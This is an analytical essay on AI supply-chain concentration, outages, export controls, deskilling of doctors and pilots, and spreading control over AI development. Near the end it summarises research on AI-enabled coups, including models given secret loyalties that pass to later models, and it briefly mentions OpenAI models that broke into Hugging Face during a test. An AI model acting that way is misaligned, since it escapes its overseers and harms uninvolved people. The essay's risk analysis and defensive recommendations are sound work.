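Suppose a doctor asks an AI service to summarize a patient's record. The hospital's system passes the request to connecting software, which picks a model provider and attaches a key identifying the hospital as a customer. Network companies direct the request to the provider's address and block malicious traffic. The provider checks the hospital's account and sends the request to a copy of the model, which usually runs on specialized chips in a cloud company's data centre. The law must also allow the provider to serve that hospital.

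The chip layer is the most concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, which does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the leading AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. A provider that buys from all three designers therefore still depends on TSMC. A shutdown of TSMC's factories would take effect slowly. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but providers would struggle to expand or to replace broken ones.

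When a cloud provider fails, its customers feel the effects immediately. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on rented computing, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched providers in a year. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers for 44 percent of the model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft, so a customer that buys from both AI companies may still depend on the same cloud. Faults at Amazon on October 20, 2025, and at Microsoft nine days later both affected AI users, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

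Network services have caused one confirmed outage that affected more than one AI service at once. Cloudflare speeds up and protects about a fifth of all websites. On November 18, 2025, a file used by its bot-detection software doubled in size, exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude for several hours, although nothing was wrong with either model.

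A request fails if any one layer fails, so each layer adds downtime. Suppose the connecting software, the network, the model provider and the cloud each work 99.5 percent of the time, independently of one another. The hospital then has no service for about 7.2 days a year. Adding a second model provider that uses the same cloud and other suppliers only reduces this to 5.5 days. If the second provider also uses a different cloud, the figure falls to 3.7 days, nearly all of it from the connecting software and the network, which the hospital still hasn't duplicated.

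### Three services down on one morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users during the same few hours. Josephine Walker wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together. The table combines times and explanations from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*.

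| Service | Timing (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | From about 13:30, for 3 hours 37 minutes | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| Claude | Ended by 16:16 | Unspecified infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period of errors | Routing error |

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies' work also depended on the Memphis centre. A problem there may have been a shared cause, but none of the three companies has confirmed one. A routing error at OpenAI seems to be a separate fault. People who lost one service may also have moved to another and overloaded it. Users complained about Google's Gemini too, but Google hadn't confirmed a wider outage at the time.

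Having a second provider did not help some customers that morning. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status page for Duke University's staff and students, records trouble with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. Location mattered in at least one case, since Grok's European connection for software developers kept working while the American ones failed.

Longer records suggest that disruption is becoming more common, but it is hard to say by how much. Ookla analysed 471 days of American data, ending on April 16, 2026, from Downdetector, a site where users report faults. It counted a day as highly disrupted for a service when reports exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined total of 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

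Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 highly disrupted days, but its growth probably inflates that number. Until mid-July 2025 it had far fewer users, so almost nobody reported problems with it. Those months lower its median for the whole period to roughly the level of one of its quietest days since then. An ordinary bad day in 2026 could therefore exceed ten times the median even if Claude had become no less reliable per user. The other three services had 12 highly disrupted days between them, still at least twice as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had only two, and its typical number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025.

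The same figures give a rough idea of how surprising September 3 was. If failures at Claude and ChatGPT were unrelated, at their early 2026 rates both would appear on the list on the same day about once a quarter. Ookla didn't cover Grok, but if Grok had as many bad days as Gemini, which had seven, all three would coincide about once in four years. An overlap within a few hours would be rarer still. Coincidence is less surprising given that there are many possible trios of AI services, and an overlap in any of them would have made news. It is still less likely than a link of some kind, though the evidence can't rule it out.

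### Dependencies that customers don't see

Some software is meant to make it easy to switch between AI models. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source example, lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The firm FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes code that stole passwords and keys and spread to other machines.

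The software that connects a company to AI providers may hold its keys to all of them, so one theft can compromise the main service and every backup. LiteLLM, which makes such software, believes the attackers who compromised it got in through Trivy, a program it used to scan its code for security problems. This is the kind of accident Perrow meant when he argued that added safeguards bring new ways to fail.

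Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because that version specifies exactly which release of each component to install and didn't use the altered files. Fixing versions takes little effort, but someone then has to install security updates deliberately. LiteLLM paused new releases while it investigated, and its staff found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

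Insurers worry about such links because they could turn many small claims into one enormous one. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss from AI in a given year. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the bill will almost never exceed $20 million. If they all come from one shared supplier, the average is the same, but there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion bill, which could bankrupt the insurer.

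*The AI resilience challenge* (November 23, 2026), by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration, where many companies rely on the same provider, from correlation, where separate systems make similar errors without sharing a provider. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that products from different sellers may run on the same underlying model or cloud. Counting suppliers can therefore give a company a false sense of security.

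Zurich's report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with its own executives, and doesn't measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost, so it is more useful as a guide to what companies should check. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the report's four categories of risk, which range from limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover to failures whose scale and causes nobody can estimate beforehand. Zurich suggests that higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions could be early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. So far the signs are mild. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of excluding it.

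### Losing a model by decision

A model can also become unavailable because somebody decides to withdraw it. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf was a coding-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, and its chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. Developers usually give more warning when they retire a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models, which is long enough to test a replacement if the customer starts immediately. Withholding a new model causes less disruption because nobody depends on it yet.

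Governments can withdraw models too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls that covered everyone abroad and all foreigners inside the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed to get around Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

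The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no way to check their nationality. The government later let trusted American organizations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1.

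TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion article by a director at a software-support company, probably exaggerates when it argues that many organizations lost a business-critical capability overnight. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, according to its June 2026 announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and the order named only two models. Most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The same order would do far more damage if it covered a model that hospitals had used for two years.

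China may gain similar powers over its own models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

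A foreign hospital that has already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model would therefore keep it but might not get the next version. The June order in the United States, by contrast, cut off people who were using a model over the internet. A hospital that uses an American online service and a downloaded Chinese model would be unlikely to lose both to a single export order, although its own government could still ban one of them.

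### Dependence as an obstacle to switching a model off

Backups can protect against losing AI through failures like these, and they also make it easier to turn AI off on purpose. If many people can't work without a model, switching it off does immediate harm, so whoever makes the decision will want strong evidence of danger first.

Suppose a provider suspects that its model has a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm, and that switching the model off would do 200 units of harm to customers. On expected harm alone, the provider should switch it off only if the fault is more than 20 percent likely to be real. If customers have backups that reduce the harm of a shutdown to 20 units, that threshold falls to 2 percent. Evidence is usually weak early in an incident, so the lower threshold could allow the provider to stop a failure before it grows. If the possible loss is ruin, the provider should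 act on even weaker evidence, but it may give more weight to certain losses today than to an uncertain catastrophe.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this reasoning. The company could withdraw the flattering update quickly because it had the previous version ready to put back. In August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers, keeping it in ChatGPT until February 2026. These users had lost a product they liked, not an essential service, and OpenAI wasn't responding to an emergency. A hospital or a power company would have a much stronger claim to keep its model running.

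Trust can make dependence worse, because people who trust a system completely are unlikely to pay for a backup. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a summary of a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, lists overreliance caused by excessive trust among the dangers of AI.

Easy switching helps customers through a shutdown but may make the provider more reluctant to order one. Customers who leave for a rival during a two-week halt may never come back. They may also move to a less careful company, in which case the halt reduces the danger less than the provider hoped. An official order that stops every company's models would solve this problem, but it would also remove the backups.

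The best backup for an outage may not be available during a safety halt. If a data centre fails, users can switch to a rival's newest model. But if the halt is due to a dangerous ability that all the strongest models share, the rival's model may have to stop too. An older or narrower model with a long record of safe use would be more likely to remain available, though it may do the job less well. Some tasks have no independent backup except people who still know how to do them.

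When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, its customers kept their service, so the halt disrupted them little. Stopping a model before release is likewise less disruptive than stopping it afterwards, and the disruption grows as customers build their work around the model.

### What each remedy covers

No single backup covers every layer, so customers have to start from the failure they want to survive.

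| Remedy | Failures it covers | Failures it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to another online provider | One provider's outage, retirement or refusal to serve | Shared clouds and networks; a rush of displaced users | A second contract and regular testing |
| Running an open-weight model locally | Internet and provider outages; foreign orders after the download | Local power or equipment failure; tasks the model can't do | Hardware, staff and security |
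| A tested exit plan | Retirement and long cut-offs | The first hours of a sudden outage | Staff time and repeated drills |
| Official oversight of suppliers | Weaknesses that no single customer can see | Sudden faults; government bans | Compliance, and slow decisions |

Switching to another provider works best when few others are doing it. Suppose three services handle 60, 30 and 10 percent of all requests, and the two smaller ones can each handle a fifth more than they normally do. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb only 8 of its 60 percentage points. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that activity at Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026. A hospital that wants guaranteed access during an outage would have to reserve capacity and pay for it all year.

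The two services will also behave differently. A prompt that produces a reliable summary from one model may work badly with another, and customers usually can't move a model they have fine-tuned to a competitor. Evolution AI, a software vendor, argues that institutions often can't diversify quickly enough for it to help. One solution is to routinely send perhaps 5 percent of ordinary requests to the second service. This keeps the account active and the staff familiar with it, and reveals most problems before an emergency, but it doesn't test whether the second service could handle the whole load.

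A locally run model protects against failures at more of the layers, including the network, the cloud and the provider's future decisions. Large open-weight models may need a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus people who can maintain it. A smaller model on a single workstation might keep the most urgent tasks going. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for summarizing a medical record but may matter more for a difficult diagnosis. Downloadable models also create a risk for everyone else, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, though this matters less for a narrow system that only reads scans.

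An exit plan specifies who decides to leave a provider, which work continues, and how the customer gets its data out. Zurich recommends that companies trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can override an AI system's decisions or switch to an alternative. The test matters most because it can reveal dependencies the plan missed. For example, switching to a second provider won't help if both use the same login service and that service fails.

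Customers can't trace every dependency, because suppliers have little reason to disclose their own weak points, but regulators can demand the information. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to prepare exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions, and it lets European authorities inspect suppliers they designate as critical. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. It didn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare.

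Dependence also weakens DORA's strongest sanction. European overseers mainly make recommendations, but if a supplier ignores these, national authorities can eventually require banks to suspend their use of its service. The authorities call a supplier critical because banks would struggle without it, so the threat is credible only if the banks can switch to another supplier.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designates suppliers, and regulators can then require them to test their resilience and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to act by the end of 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that heavy reliance on a few companies' models creates single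 points of failure, according to Evolution AI's summary of its report. The Board has no power over suppliers, so national authorities have to decide how to respond.

DORA and the British regime were written for finance, so the hospital in the earlier example would have to ask its AI providers which clouds, networks and connecting software they use, and include a right to that information in its contracts.

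## Keeping people able to work without AI

A doctor who can still read a scan unaided doesn't need an AI model's provider, cloud or network, and she learned to read scans in a different way from the model. Of a hospital's possible backups, her skill is probably the least likely to fail for the same reason as its AI. It would also remain available if a safety halt stopped every company's strongest models. A power cut could still stop both her and the AI, and if she trained by following a model's suggestions, she may have picked up its mistakes. Procedures that don't involve AI, such as paper charts or a fixed daily limit on a bank customer's transfers, offer similar protection.

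### How the loss stays hidden

Skills fade without practice, and routine use of AI removes the practice. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 10 percent of tumours on their own and 5 percent with AI. After three years of mostly following the AI, they might miss 20 percent on their own, but the hospital's records would still show 5 percent, so it would discover the decline only during an AI outage.

New staff may never acquire the skill. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate code but understood it much less well. Among them, students with weak backgrounds handed in code as accurate as that of stronger students but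 scored lower when questioned about it, so a manager who saw only the finished work couldn't have told the two groups apart. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this problem is general, because data on AI adoption mostly track the use of existing skills and rarely show whether new ones are forming.

### Doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then turned it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The study covered 1,443 patients examined without AI by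 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The centres' caseload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that the extra work might be responsible. The results with AI give this some support, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days when the AI was on, still below their unaided rate before it arrived. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would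 lower detection both with and without AI, but so might doctors becoming less attentive.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference well within the margin of error. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after its removal once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

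The two studies may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. This is reassuring about a permanent withdrawal but less so about a sudden outage, which would affect doctors who had used the AI the day before. There is little other clinical evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they compared only six doctors.

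### Randomized trials with beginners

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code, but they weren't significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17 percent difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

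The AI group's results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
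| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. A larger study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It included three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and the researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 71 percent right and the others 77 percent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints got 76 percent. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the AI group may have scored lower partly because they had less patience, not less ability.

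Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no loss in unaided performance. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without AI, then asked everyone questions about it without AI. People who had used AI did at least as well as those who hadn't, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so they may have remembered a good answer that the AI had helped them find. The result doesn't show that they could solve a new problem alone.

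All these trials lasted about an hour or less, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that such results don't establish a durable loss of skill. But the results suggest that a trainee should attempt a task before seeing the AI's answer.

### What aviation regulators required

Airlines have faced this problem for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that airline pilots use automation 90 percent of the time. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) warned of an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. That July, an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the plane get too slow.

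Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a test of 30 experienced airline pilots using only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores on each manoeuvre ranged from 2.4 to 3.2. Yet 80 percent of them had reported that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

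Some skills last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still control the plane and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This is a bad sign for people who rely on AI, because AI mostly takes over mental work.

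In November 2013, the FAA issued a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add manual exercises to their training. These include recovering from a stall, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. For real flights, the FAA only makes recommendations. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions permit, but to avoid quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them.

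It's unclear whether any of this worked. Three years after the first warning, the Inspector General found that the FAA didn't know whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Of the nine airlines the Inspector General's auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. The FAA later drew up the *SAFO Survey for Training* to ask 324 operators what they had done about the 2017 advice, but a survey of policies can't establish whether pilots fly better. Crash records can't either, because crashes are too rare and have too many causes. The Inspector General also cites a NASA study in which pilots' responses to rehearsed emergencies didn't carry over well to unexpected ones, so some drills should be a surprise.

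### How often a hospital should practise

A hospital can estimate how many days a year to run without AI by comparing the work it loses on practice days with the work that practice saves in an outage. Suppose its staff read 200 scans a day with AI. Assume that:

- the AI makes them faster but not more accurate;
- it is down five days a year;
- a scan left unread in an outage does three times as much harm as one postponed on a practice day, because the hospital can practise on quiet days and turn the AI back on in an emergency.

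The yearly loss, measured in postponed scans, is then (practice days + 3 × outage days) × the number of scans left unread on a day without AI. Each added practice day reduces that last number, but by less than the one before. The figures below are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them for a real hospital.

| Practice days a year | Unread scans per day without AI | Yearly loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
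| 0 | 130 | 1,950 |
| 4 | 80 | 1,520 |
| 12 | 50 | 1,350 |
| 24 | 45 | 1,755 |

Practising once a month is the best of these options. It postpones 12 × 50 = 600 scans a year. On each outage day, it lets staff read 80 more scans, which count as 240 postponed ones because an unread scan is assumed to do three times as much harm in an outage as on a practice day. Monthly practice is therefore better than no practice if the AI is down for more than 600/240 = 2.5 days a year. In the earlier example of a hospital's AI supply chain, even a second provider on a different cloud left 3.7 days of downtime, so monthly practice would still be worthwhile. If an unread scan did only as much harm in an outage as on a practice day, the break-even point would be 600/80 = 7.5 days, and monthly practice would not be worthwhile.

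One long outage may also do more harm than the same number of outage days spread over many years, because the backlog keeps growing and postponed scans become urgent. The calculation leaves this out, so it understates the value of practice. But staff would probably regain much of their speed within a few weeks, so earlier practice helps most at the start of an outage.

The hospital would have to turn the AI off centrally, as the Polish centres did, because people may use it even when asked not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings.

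### When a human backup is worth its price

Practice days are harder to justify if AI makes doctors more accurate, because some patients get worse care on those days. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients with AI and 46.6 percent without it. At those rates, a hospital that did 20 colonoscopies on each of 12 practice days a year would miss adenomas in about 30 more patients. Most colonoscopies can wait until an outage ends, so the practice doesn't seem worth the missed adenomas. The harm may be much smaller elsewhere, since AI didn't improve detection among the experienced doctors in Norway.

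Hospitals can often avoid this drawback by having doctors practise in other ways. A doctor can record her own reading of a scan before she sees the AI's, which takes extra time but still lets the AI catch what she missed. She can also practise on old scans or recorded colonoscopies with known results, much as pilots use simulators.

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Accountants lost little when they stopped adding long columns by hand, because they can replace a broken calculator in minutes. A human backup is worth keeping when a stoppage would do serious harm before anyone could restore or replace the AI, and when people can do the job well enough to help. Reading stroke patients' scans, setting drug doses in intensive care and keeping a power grid stable probably meet both conditions. Translating a company's marketing doesn't meet the first, because it can wait.

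People are too slow to take over some urgent jobs from AI. If a bank's AI checks millions of card payments a day for fraud, the bank couldn't afford enough staff to do the same. If the AI became unavailable, the bank could lower spending limits and have trained staff check only the largest payments. It would still have to employ enough staff for these checks and keep them in practice.

Organizations also need skilled people to notice when a working AI makes a mistake. Anthropic gives this as a reason for studying how programmers learn, since people can't oversee AI-written code if they can't find its errors. Even a hospital whose AI almost never goes down may want some doctors who can tell when it has misread a scan.

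## Spreading control over AI among many developers and states

A hospital with a second AI provider and doctors who can work without AI may cope with losing a model, but it has no say in how developers build the next one. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most important of those decisions. Taleb's writing on industries and states contains an argument for spreading such decisions among many parties, none of them dominant.

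### Small units that fail separately

Taleb's standard example is aviation. He writes in *Antifragile* that one plane's crash doesn't involve other planes, so the error stays confined and people learn from it. He contrasts planes with banks in a passage of the book that Pearson quotes, saying that every plane crash makes the next one less likely, while every bank crash makes the next one more likely.

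How much one firm's failure harms others depends largely on debt. Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility* reproduces an essay in which Taleb explains that when a heavily indebted firm fails, its lenders lose money and become reluctant to renew other firms' loans. He thinks the collapse of technology shares in 2000 did less damage because those companies had raised money by selling shares, so their failures didn't spread in this way.

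The argument for spreading control holds only if failures stay local, the survivors learn from them, and nobody rescues a failing unit and lets it grow until its next failure is too big to absorb.

In *The Calm Before the Storm*, Taleb and Treverton (2015) apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that centralization reduces small local failures, such as corruption among provincial officials, but makes disastrous national ones more likely. In a hypothetical country of ten provinces, the central government sets one policy for all of them and makes a serious mistake one year in ten. Under the square law, a mistake that hits all ten does 100 units of harm, or 10 a year on average. If each province sets its own policy and errs just as often, at least one makes a mistake in about 65 percent of years. The country looks worse run, but each mistake does only 1 unit of harm and the average falls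 to 1 a year.

Taleb and Treverton's main evidence is a comparison of Syria, which seemed stable until 2011, with Lebanon, where a long civil war had left power divided among several groups. Lebanon withstood the war in Syria, and in 2013 its rate of violent death was lower than that of Washington, D.C. But Lebanon's banking system collapsed in 2019, and by 2023 the currency had lost more than 95 percent of its value. Taleb and Treverton also list heavy debt as a warning sign, but they didn't mention that Lebanon was heavily in debt. Dividing power among many groups gave little protection against the failure of banks they all used.

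They exempt the military, which they think needs a single structure. This exemption makes their argument harder to apply to AI. Taleb had said in The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014) that it is always very good to have a weak state, but someone who agrees with him about provinces could still want one chain of command over AI that works as a weapon.

### Whether AI development meets the conditions

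Many AI failures, such as a misread scan, stay local. Failures of the most capable systems are more likely to spread. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test harmed a company that had no part in it. Rival developers also share clouds, networks and chip factories, so one developer's failure can affect others. When an AI company fails as a business, how far the damage spreads depends on how it raised its money. Shareholders mostly bear their own losses, but if the company borrowed to build data centres, its lenders may also lend less to its competitors.

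People learn from accidents more slowly than the example of aviation suggests, even in aviation. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after automated software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Investigators soon suspected the software, but airlines kept flying the model, and a second plane with the same design crashed in Ethiopia the following March for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

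Air-accident investigators can examine the wreckage without the airline's permission, whereas outsiders who study an AI failure usually depend on what the developer shows them. Governments have begun to narrow this gap. Since January 2026, for example, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Reporting cannot help after a catastrophe with no recovery, because nobody could use the lesson.

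The third condition came up in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government backstop could help pay for chips. She soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, reasoning that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. This is almost exactly Taleb's position, but it may be hard to maintain once hospitals and armies depend on a particular company's models. A private rescue can also leave fewer, larger developers. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a struggling developer.

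AI development therefore meets the conditions fairly well for ordinary product failures, but poorly for cases where an accident spreads beyond the developer or someone misuses a dangerous capability.

### What a dominant developer could do with its power

Seizing a country has always required accomplices. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove this obstacle by doing the accomplices' work. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

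- A head of state or company could openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law.
- Someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the later models it helps to build.
- A small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

The more accomplices a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If a plot needs 20 officials and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it, it has about a 12 percent chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 18 of them, that chance rises to 81 percent.

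A successful coup of this kind could amount to ruin. Past dictatorships fell partly because their armies or officials deserted them, and a regime that no longer needed soldiers or officials might last indefinitely. No one has seized a country this way, so the argument depends on what future systems may be able to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest capabilities so that no small group has sole access.

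Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes three ways competition can reduce this danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. With several developers, more outsiders have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty and a commercial reason to expose it. Each developer also has to sell its best models to keep up with the others, so it can't easily keep them to itself. A government with limited attention is also less likely to become closely entangled with any one of five companies than with a single national project. Taleb and Treverton make a similar point about coups. They think Greece's colonels could take power in 1967 because one centre controlled the country, and that Italy, which also had severe unrest, avoided a coup because it had several centres far apart.

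Rivals are a weak check if the leader is far ahead. Forethought worries that a developer whose AI has taken over AI research could get far ahead of everyone else, and suggests making such a leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. It also proposes requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Selling the weights would limit the leader's advantage, but it would also give more companies a copy that someone could steal.

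### Defence that doesn't need a trusted centre

A dominant party could also do lasting harm through an honest mistake that nobody else can correct. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates his philosophy of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which the title abbreviates. According to P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism*, he first set it out in November 2023, partly in reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, in this case the ones that protect people without giving a central authority more power.

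Buterin argues that decentralization, defence and acceleration are all needed. Decentralized acceleration without defence may prevent a dictatorship for a while, but if attacking remains easier than defending, either catastrophe stays likely or someone offers protection and then takes permanent control. Centralized defence exposes everyone to the errors and abuses of whoever runs it. Decentralized defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth, and he thinks it cannot last because anyone who quietly keeps advancing will get ahead.

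His most developed example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already everywhere, pocket testers can detect the new virus, and medical facilities can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies away. As an illustration, if each case would otherwise infect three people, filters might halve that to 1.5, and masks and isolation might cut it by another 40 percent to 0.9. Cases then decline even though many people ignored the advice and no authority compelled them.

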